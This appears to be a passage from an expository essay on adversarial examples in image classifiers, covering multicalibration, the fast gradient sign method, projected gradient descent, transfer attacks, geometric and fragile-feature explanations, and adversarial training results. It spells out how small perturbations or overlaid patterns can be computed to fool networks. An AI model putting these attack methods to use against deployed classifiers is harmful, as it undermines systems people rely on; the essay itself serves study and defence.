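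Multicalibration is relative to the collection $\mathcal{C}$, much as efficiency is relative to an observer. A predictor can pass every test that a casual visitor would think of and still fail one that a taxi driver would think of. The comparison is imperfect because a developer has to fix the tests in advance, while people can invent new ones after seeing how the system behaves. Multicalibration also needs enough data from each group, so it gives no assurance about very rare groups.

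Multicalibration is also defined relative to the distribution $D$ that supplies the inputs, so it can fail when someone else chooses them. Suppose the developer has corrected the classifier in the example so that it reports 25% confidence on images with the feature. An opponent who submits only such images raises its error rate from 3% to 75%, but the reported confidence is still right. An opponent who has tried the 400 images beforehand can submit only the 300 that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier is then wrong every time but still reports 25% confidence. If the opponent alters images in ways that $D$ would never produce, the formula does not limit the errors.

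Even an innocent change of source can matter. Half of the images that Shankar and colleagues used came from ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose makers had followed ImageNet's original procedure closely. The best network fell from 95.5% on the old images to 89.6% on the new ones, and every network in the study lost accuracy, while each of the five people stayed within one point of their earlier score. (Shankar and colleagues measured accuracy rather than calibration, but a network would stay calibrated through such a drop only if its confidence fell as well.)

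### Access to the predictor

Dwork, Kim and colleagues restated the idea as a guessing game in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2021). An auditor receives an input together with an outcome. The outcome is either the real one, $y$, or a simulated one, $\tilde y$, which a computer draws at random using the predictor's own probability. The predictor passes if no auditor $A$ in a given class $\mathcal{A}$ can tell the two apart:

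$$\Big|\Pr\big[A(x,y,p)=1\big]-\Pr\big[A(x,\tilde y,p)=1\big]\Big|\;\le\;\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } A\in\mathcal{A}.$$

In the 10,000-image example, an auditor could raise an alarm whenever the feature is present and the label is wrong. With the real outcomes, the alarm goes off on 3% of all images. With outcomes simulated from a constant confidence of 97%, it goes off on 0.12%, because the simulation makes only 12 of the 400 labels wrong. The auditor can detect the classifier's failure from this difference unless the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is three percentage points or more. A loose tolerance can thus hide a small group of inputs on which the classifier is usually wrong.

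This version specifies how much the observer may know about the system. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access: the observer may see only the outcome, may also see the prediction for that input, may ask for predictions on other inputs, or may read the predictor's code. The second level corresponds to multicalibration. Goodfellow and colleagues had the highest level of access when they calculated the panda perturbation from the network. Dwork and colleagues showed how to build predictors that pass at every level, though the stricter levels can require much more computation. But the probabilities in the formula are still averages over $D$, so even a predictor that passes when the observer can read its code has no guarantee on inputs that an opponent picks.

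### A criterion that holds only in the limit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a standard that does not depend on a distribution. The standard applies to a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them each day as a separate process proves more theorems. The probabilities act as prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a claim is worth 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A trader is a polynomial-time strategy for buying and selling shares, meaning that its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

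A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it is far too slow for practical use.

The criterion fits the comparison with share prices better than multicalibration does, because traders can choose which claims to bet on. Suppose the system overprices a rare type of claim that keeps appearing and that a trader can recognise. The system can't make up for this with good prices on other claims. Unless it eventually corrects the error, the trader's gains will grow without limit, and the system will fail the criterion.

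The logical induction criterion is weak because it requires prices to improve only eventually, with no deadline, so a trader may win any finite amount first. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market meets the criterion. A system could therefore meet it and still err, in ways people can predict, on every question they ask it this century.

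## How a tiny perturbation defeats an accurate classifier

A classifier can score well on a benchmark, or pass a test of multicalibration, and still get some inputs wrong. An attacker can search for those inputs directly. With neural networks, the search takes little computation because the attacker can use the same kind of calculation that developers use in training.

Both start from a loss function $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. Here $\theta$ stands for the network's internal numbers, $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the network's confidence in the correct label, which is 0 at 100% confidence and 4.6 at 1%. Developers adjust $\theta$ to lower the average loss over ordinary images, and a benchmark estimates how far they have succeeded. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and adjusts the image,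 to raise the loss as far as the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ allows:

$$\text{expected loss}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

$$\text{worst-case loss}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

A network's worst-case loss can be far higher than its expected loss. Suppose the loss is 0.01 on every test image, but each image has a neighbour within the perturbation budget on which the loss is 10. These neighbours do not affect the benchmark, because hardly any of them will appear in a test set. An attacker who wants a particular mistake, such as "gibbon", looks for a neighbour that minimises the loss computed with that label instead of the correct one.

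### What "imperceptible" means in practice

The budget is meant to keep the correct label obvious to people. A computer cannot check that, so researchers limit a norm, which measures the size of $\delta$. The max norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, and the Euclidean norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Some attacks instead limit how many pixels may change.

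None of these corresponds to what people notice. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a photograph of an ox that a network labels "traffic light" after an attack. Under a max-norm budget, the changes visibly distort the smooth sky, but when the attack may alter only a few pixels, they are hidden in the grass.

Researchers also allow changes large enough for people to see. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in images from MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. These changes are obvious, but people can still read the digits easily. "Imperceptible" therefore often means that a change doesn't affect a person's answer.

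The norm of a change is an unreliable guide to how it affects what people see. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, who trained classifiers to resist attack and then computed changes, with a Euclidean norm of up to 30, that still fooled them. (Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 on this measure, and the most they can differ is 388.) The same changes altered the judgements of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random changes of norm 30 did not. If a change makes people see a different animal, the classifier's new label is arguably correct. A limit on the norm can also rule out changes that nobody would notice, such as moving a photograph sideways by one pixel, which may change many of its values a great deal.

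These difficulties matter little for the smallest attacks. Changing all 150,528 values in an image by one step on the 256-level scale produces a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of only about 1.5.

### Mistakes that separate networks share

Szegedy and colleagues posed the attacker's problem the other way round in 2013. Instead of fixing a budget and maximising the loss, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce a chosen label $l$:

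$$\text{minimise } \lVert r\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and }\ x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The last condition keeps every pixel value within its legal range. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they used a standard optimisation method to find a small change that also gave a low loss for the label $l$.

The method worked on every image tested, for every network studied. It made AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, label a random selection of photographs of other things "ostrich". The average distortion across 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 256.

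"Intriguing properties of neural networks" calculates the most that each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a change passing through it. The limits for the eight main layers multiply to nearly 800,000. A limit this high allows for adversarial examples but does not prove that they exist, whereas a low enough limit would have ruled them out.

Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network often fools others. Szegedy and colleagues trained two small networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training images, then computed changes to the test images that made the first network misclassify all of them. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of the altered images, compared with 2.1% of the unaltered images and 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network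 misclassified 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% with random noise of that size. A third network, trained on the same images as the first but with layers of different sizes, misclassified 98% of the images with the enlarged changes.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that networks can fail this way despite high test accuracy because adversarial examples lie in tiny "pockets" scattered throughout the space of images. They compared these examples to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line although some lie arbitrarily close to every point. This would explain why test sets miss adversarial examples, but not why the examples transfer between networks trained on different images, since there is no obvious reason for those networks to have pockets in the same places.

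### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 2014. It begins with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. After a perturbation $\delta$, the score is

$$w\cdot(x+\delta)=w\cdot x+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\delta_i .$$

If the attacker may change each input by at most $\epsilon$, the score rises most when the attacker adds $\epsilon$ to every input with a positive weight and subtracts $\epsilon$ from every input with a negative weight, so that $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. This raises the score by $\epsilon mn$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average absolute value of their weights. The opposite change lowers the score by the same amount. For a given $m$, the effect on the score grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more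 than $\epsilon$.

Take an image with 150,528 inputs, the usual number for an ImageNet network. Let every weight be either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and let $\epsilon$ be 1/255. A change aligned with the weights moves the score by

$$150{,}528\times 0.01\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx 5.9 .$$

If each input instead goes up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the effects cancel. The typical size of what remains (its standard deviation) is

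$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times 0.01\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx 0.015 .$$

The aligned change is more powerful by a factor of $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388. Suppose, for example, the classifier chooses between "panda" and "gibbon", and a score of $s$ gives a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-s})$ in "panda". A score of 2.94 then means 95% confidence.

| Change of 1/255 to every input | Typical effect on the score | Confidence in "panda" |
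|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95% |
| Random directions | 0.015 up or down | 94.9% to 95.1% |
| Three quarters of the inputs moved against "panda", the rest towards it | 2.95 down | 49.8% |
| All inputs moved against "panda" | 5.9 down | 5% |

Ordinary test noise does not reveal the weakness because random changes almost never line up well enough to reverse the label. For changes of 1/255, the chance is less than 1 in $10^{8000}$. To match the effect of the aligned change, random noise would have to be 388 times as strong, or one and a half times the whole range from black to full brightness. Training with noise hardly helps. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random changes as large as those the attacker was allowed to make, and their attack still succeeded on 86.2% of the test images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

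The factor of 388 holds for weights and changes of any size, but only if the weights are all equally large, which is the attacker's best case. It would be about 310 if the weights followed a bell curve, and small if the classifier relied on only a few pixels.

Deep networks are not linear, but an attacker can treat the loss as if it were linear close to a given image. The gradient $\nabla_x L$, which lists how steeply the loss rises with each input, takes the place of the weights:

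$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It takes a single step, and they used it to make the panda image. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. The deeper network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

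The linear explanation also accounts for transfer, in which a change aimed at one network fools another. As the table shows, an attacker who gets only three quarters of the directions right can still reverse the label, so the change should work on any network that has learned roughly similar weights. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misread the same altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found fixed patterns that each fooled a network on most natural images and also worked on other networks. That would be very unlikely if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) still links transfer to the alignment of perturbations with a model's weights.

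Taken strictly, though, the linear explanation is false. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) studied networks whose output is made up of many linear pieces. The explanation implies that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on the same piece, but they lay on different ones, and the output bent more often in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also reports that the single-step attack produced errors on 63% to 69% of ImageNet images for budgets from 2 to 32 steps out of 256, whereas a sixteenfold increase in budget would have done far more damage to a linear classifier. The weaker claim that many small changes in a well-chosen direction add up still holds, and it is enough to explain why noise tests miss the problem.

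Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples are plain errors, because it is not rational for a classifier to respond to changes finer than the precision of its input. They attributed these errors to the near-linear components that developers favour because they make networks easy to train. For comparison, they tested a network whose units respond only to inputs close to a learned point. Under attack, it misclassified 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was just 1.2%. This low confidence when wrong brings the network closer to epistemic efficiency under attack, although it generalises too poorly to be of much use.

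### How close errors must be in many dimensions

Another explanation depends less on how networks work and more on the spaces their inputs occupy. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) based it on their task with two concentric spheres in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Besides the network that learned a misshapen ellipsoid, they trained one on 50 million points from spheres in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new points. Yet when they searched only the surface of the inner sphere, which has a radius of 1, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on it. The two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

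They proved that errors on such a sphere have to be close to most points if they are at all common. Let $p$ be the accuracy on the inner sphere and $n$ the number of dimensions. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. The proof considers the arrangement that keeps errors as far as possible from everything else, a single cap around one pole. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a cap with 1% of the surface begins 0.98 above the plane of the equator. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface is near the equator, so a cap with 1% of it begins only 0.10 above that plane. To double this distance, a developer would have to cut the error rate from 1% to less than 2 in a million.

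The theorem applies to every classifier, but it only limits how far away errors can be if the classifier makes any. One of the networks that Gilmer and colleagues tested learned a perfect boundary when given unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that separates the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, after training on a modest amount of data.

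Ordinary training can even lead a network away from a perfect solution. In another experiment, Gilmer and colleagues started a network at settings that made no errors, then trained it further. The average loss on test points, which is the quantity a benchmark estimates, fell further, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 training steps they could find adversarial examples.

These are clearly errors, because a point's distance from the centre determines its correct label. On the geometric account, adversarial examples are mistakes that a large enough test set would also reveal, and an attacker finds them sooner. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that the only way to make a classifier more robust on the spheres is to make it more accurate.

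Shafahi and colleagues extended the geometric argument to images, which they treated as points in a cube with one dimension per input. Pick a label $c$ and a random image that belongs to it. For the Euclidean norm, the classifier either already gets the image wrong or has an adversarial example within $\epsilon$ of it, with probability at least

$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

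The theorem assumes that the classifier gives every point in the cube a label, with no option to answer "don't know", and that it gives the label $c$ to at most half of the cube. Of 1,000 labels, at most one can cover more than half. The assumption that is harder to meet concerns $U_c$, the highest density that images of class $c$ reach anywhere in the cube. $U_c$ equals 1 if the images are spread evenly over the cube and grows as they bunch together.

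With $\epsilon=10$, or about 6.6 steps out of 256 per input if the change is spread evenly over 150,528 inputs, the fraction in the formula is about $2\times10^{-275}$. Adversarial examples are then practically certain unless $U_c$ is enormous, which it may well be. If the images of a class used only half the range of each input, $U_c$ would be at least $2^{150{,}528}$, a number with more than 45,000 digits, and the formula would guarantee nothing. It also guarantees nothing for a max-norm budget of 4/255, even if the images are spread evenly. Shafahi and colleagues derived a tighter version for that case, but it helps only when the label covers a very small share of the cube.

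Shafahi and colleagues also showed that a large number of dimensions does not by itself determine how vulnerable a classifier is. Enlarging MNIST digits by repeating each pixel adds inputs, but the change needed to defeat every possible classifier also grows, in step with the size of the picture. The variety of the images seems to matter more. Digits enlarged to 3,136 inputs were much harder to attack than the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 inputs each, with or without adversarial training. They called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

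*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) describes real images as concentrated on a thin surface within the space of all possible images. Training fixes the classifier's answers on that surface, but a great many directions lead off it, and a small step in some of them leads to wrong answers. This may well describe photographs, but it can't explain every adversarial example, because the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found lay on the spheres from which their data was drawn.

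Geometry does not require classifiers to fail as badly as they do in practice. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. A much more robust classifier with the same accuracy is therefore geometrically possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats the theorems as a warning about high dimensions and doubts that they explain practical adversarial examples on their own.

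### Cues that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any number $\phi(x)$ that one can compute from an image, such as how furry it looks, scaled so that its average is 0. With two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after an attack:

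$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[y\,\phi(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \text{robust: }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0,$$

where $\delta$ ranges over the changes within the budget. A network that has to lower its average loss will use any useful feature, whether it is robust or not. If photographs contain faint patterns that really do distinguish dogs from cats, but that a small change can reverse, the network will learn them and an attacker can exploit them.

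Their main experiment tested whether such patterns exist:

1. Take a training image, for example a dog.
2. Choose another label, for example "cat", and compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network give that label.
3. Put the altered image, which still looks like a dog to people, into a new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

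Nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. Yet when Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random, the trained network correctly classified 63.3% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would give 10%. Training on the original images gave 95.3%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 87.9% and 96.6%.

The perturbations might contain faint traces of cats that people could also recognise, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a small effect of this kind when the labels are random. They also ran a version in which the labels followed a fixed rule, so that, say, every dog was labelled "cat". Relying on visible shapes would then have led the network to wrong answers, because it was trained to label anything shaped like a dog as a "cat". The network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet, so it must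 have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real photographs.

This gives another explanation of why attacks transfer between networks, since networks that learn from similar images tend to pick up the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

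A second experiment supports the theory less than it first seemed to. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and found that a network trained on it in the ordinary way gained considerable robustness. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), robust accuracy was 2.0% with a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained fragile features.

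Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the idea that they are as useful as ordinary features, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone. Other work suggests they are less alien than they appear. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many of them may respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations from many networks for the same image and found shapes that people could identify, including a frog.

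The fragile-feature account makes it harder to call the failure an error. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a "human phenomenon", because the fragile features are the wrong ones to use only by people's idea of similarity. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes training as "too smart" rather than "too dumb". A defender of the efficiency assumption might add that the network is responding to real evidence that people cannot see.

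That defence works for unaltered photographs but not for attacked ones. A cashier who checks banknotes only by their watermark may have good reason to trust it, but is still wrong to accept a forgery with the watermark printed on plain paper. Likewise, the altered picture still shows a dog, so "cat" is an error by the developers' standard. The network also had evidence against its answer, since the dog's shape was still visible. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* objected that networks answer confidently even when a picture's fine detail and overall shape point to different labels. If people could tell that such conflicts often cause mistakes, an epistemically efficient classifier would at least have reported less confidence.

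Some adversarial examples don't use fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues conceded in 2019. Crawford and colleagues call these "adversarial bugs", flaws specific to one network. To identify them, they trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting values, then checked whether the altered image changed the four networks' combined answer. If it didn't, the attack had probably exploited a bug.

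Crawford and colleagues also applied slight random crops, rotations, flips and colour shifts to altered CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time, but examples made specifically not to transfer returned to the correct label about 86% of the time. Bugs were common when the budget was small, while most successful attacks with larger budgets relied on fragile features. There is probably no sharp line between the two, and Crawford and colleagues warn that their test may not suit every kind of network.

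Whether a weakness is a bug or a fragile feature affects how widely people can use it. An attacker generally needs access to a network to exploit its bug, and a small rotation of the picture may undo the attack. A fragile feature comes from the data, so anyone who trains their own network on similar images may find it, and can then try it on a system whose internals they have never seen.

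## Whether better classifiers are harder to fool

If efficiency comes with capability, classifiers should become harder to fool as they become more accurate. With ordinary training, they have not become harder to fool for an attacker who can use the network itself to compute changes to the image. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, cut accuracy to below 10% for nearly all classifiers that had not been trained on attacked images (adversarial training).

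### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for the internal numbers $\theta$ that give the lowest expected loss. Adversarial training looks for those that give the lowest worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

This is a min-max problem. The attacker picks the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most on each image, and the developer picks the $\theta$ that gives the lowest loss under those changes.

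Nobody can find the worst change to an image exactly, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

$$\delta_t=\mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\Big(\delta_{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta_{t-1},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and "clip" cuts back any value that has gone over the perturbation budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 as follows:

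1. Start each training image with a random change within the budget of 8/255.
2. Take ten steps of 2/255, recomputing the gradient each time.
3. Adjust $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered images, while keeping the loss on the originals low.
4. Repeat with new images.

The attack has to run again for every batch of images because the network's weaknesses change as $\theta$ changes. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step that includes the attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

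A network can also learn to defeat the attack used in training without becoming robust. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied adversarial training to ImageNet and found that some networks classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. The attack used the correct label to compute each change to an image, and the networks had learned to infer the label from the change.

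### How researchers measure robust accuracy

Some defences make a network's gradients useless to an attacker but leave the errors in place, so a test that relies on gradients will miss those errors. AutoAttack guards against this by combining four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes. Another, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The last, Square Attack, needs no gradients because it tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. An image counts as a success for the network only if all four attacks fail. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives this mixture of attacks as a reason to trust the results.

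*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that when more than 50 defended models were retested with AutoAttack, all but one had lower robust accuracy than earlier claimed, often by more than 10 percentage points. It also cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, so even AutoAttack's figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results. VanillaBench, a single-author preprint by Bunzel from July 2026, compares all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The adversarially trained networks fall into four tracks, each with its own images and its own limit on how much an attack may change them. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but with 100 labels instead of ten.

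| Track | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy against the same design | Mean loss against the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points | 12.01 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points | 7.71 points |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points | 29.47 points |
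| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points | 17.88 points |

Comparing networks of the same design gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary networks also have other advantages. The estimate is still approximate for the CIFAR tracks, where Bunzel often had to use a similar design instead of the exact one. With exact matches alone, the mean loss ranges from 4 to 14 points across the four tracks. Only two adversarially trained networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. An earlier paper, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), likewise estimated a loss of about 10 points on ImageNet for the type of network it studied.

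The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has an accuracy of 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% on adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For the most robust ImageNet network, the figures are 78.80% and 62.12%. The newest networks listed date from 2024, so later work may have improved on these results.

Among adversarially trained networks, the more accurate ones tend to be harder to fool. The four ImageNet networks that Reznik and colleagues studied had clean accuracies of 71.0%, 74.7%, 78.8% and 79.7%, and their accuracies under attack rose in the same order, from 42.2% to 49.7%, 60.1% and 62.3%. This fits the expectation that exploits become rarer as capability grows, but the pattern doesn't hold across networks with different training. The weakest of the four kept 42.2% accuracy under attack, while AutoAttack reduces nearly every ordinarily trained network to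 below 10%, including ones with higher clean accuracy.

### Robustness outside the training budget

Robust accuracy depends heavily on the budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 46.95% with a budget of 8/255, 22.29% with 16/255 and 11.48% with 32/255. Guessing would give 10%.

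How easily a classifier is fooled also depends on the kind of change made to its input. Talluri describes a 2023 study that tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most effective attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

Reznik and colleagues looked for errors without a perturbation budget. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust networks would confidently label differently, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks used in the search agreed with people about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%). The average had to be about 50% however good the networks were, because the two networks used for each picture disagreed and exactly one of them had to match each person's choice.

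A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with a given person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap suggests that training against small perturbations does not make a network draw category boundaries where people do. The pictures were unusual, however, so the test gives little evidence of how often such disagreements arise with ordinary photographs.

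### What scale does without adversarial training

Larger networks and larger training sets might still protect against simpler attacks. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 networks whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The researchers altered the test images in ways that people had designed without access to any of the networks. Some alterations shifted the colours, laid a pattern of circles or polygons over the picture, or moved the object to a new background. Others added blur, noise or fog, or replaced the photograph with a drawing or painting of the same kind of thing.

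Attack success here means the share of images that a network labelled correctly before the alteration but not after it. Its average over the six categories of alteration fell by 3.16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training images, and by 13.39 points for each tenfold increase in parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

Large networks usually have large training sets, so the figure for each includes some of the effect of the other. When Zimmerli and colleagues estimated both effects together, the benefit of a tenfold increase in data shrank to 0.46 points, while the benefit of size stayed at 12.53. By that estimate, going from the study's smallest training set to its largest would lower attack success by only about two points. The networks also differed in design and data quality, so the estimate does not show the effect of changing only one factor.

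Attacks on the best network, DINOv2-G, succeeded 10.3% of the time on average, compared with nearly 50% for ResNet50, a much smaller and older design. DINOv2-G trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Two networks that trained on about 155 times as many images from the web did almost as well.

A network's accuracy on unaltered images was a poor guide to how easily it could be fooled. BEiT-L and SwinV2-L both scored 87.2% on the original ImageNet images, but the heaviest circle pattern fooled BEiT-L on 71.0% of the images it had classified correctly and SwinV2-L on only 12.2%.

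These failures matter for efficiency because a person can plan the alteration without computing anything from the network. One polygon pattern at half opacity made ResNet50 lose 99.6% of its correct answers, so anyone who knew this could predict an error on almost any image. The same pattern fooled DINOv2-G only 18.3% of the time. The pattern that worked best on one network also tended to work best on others of the same design, so an attacker could choose an effective pattern knowing only what type of network a system used.

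Six people took a simpler version of the polygon test, with ten possible labels and 25 images at each level of opacity. Zimmerli and colleagues gave five networks the same ten labels on a larger set of images:

| Opacity of the pattern | None | 25% | 38% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of six) | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| ResNet50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet50, retrained on a similar pattern | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
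| ViT-B | 99.7% | 98.2% | 90.0% | 59.5% |
| CLIP-ViT-B | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |

People could therefore still recognise the objects, so the networks' mistakes were real errors. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that people consistently outperformed all the models, but their figures support this only at the highest opacity. At 25%, three of the networks scored higher than people. Even people's lead of about six points at 50% rests on 150 human answers. The test also left out DINOv2-G, which resists this pattern far better than its smaller relative DINOv2-B, so the largest networks may already match people on it.

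Such training can be specific to the pattern used. Three passes through a training set with a similar pattern on half its images raised ResNet50's accuracy at the highest opacity from 26.2% to 87.2%. The retrained network also coped with polygons of other shapes and sizes, but did less well when the pattern had new colours. The three retrained networks scored 75% to 77% on unaltered ImageNet images, compared with 80.0% for the original.

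Zimmerli and colleagues extended the trend for data alone and calculated that networks trained on images from sources other than the web would need about 263 trillion images to bring attack success to zero. Extending their formula for size in the same way gives a network of only about 35 billion parameters. Both numbers lie far outside the range of the study, and there is no reason to expect a straight-line trend to continue to zero, so neither is a forecast. But the outlook depends heavily on which trend one extends. The study also left out attacks that use gradients, to which ordinary networks have very little resistance.

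### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked in 2024 how far scale could take adversarial training itself. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on as many as 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which mixed clean and attacked performance. If the artificial images were as good as real ones, it would be

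$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants estimated from the results. (These $D$ and $\alpha$ are not the image source and step size of the earlier formulas.) More parameters shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects $E$. Converted to accuracy, this remaining loss implied a ceiling of about 90% with a budget of 8/255.

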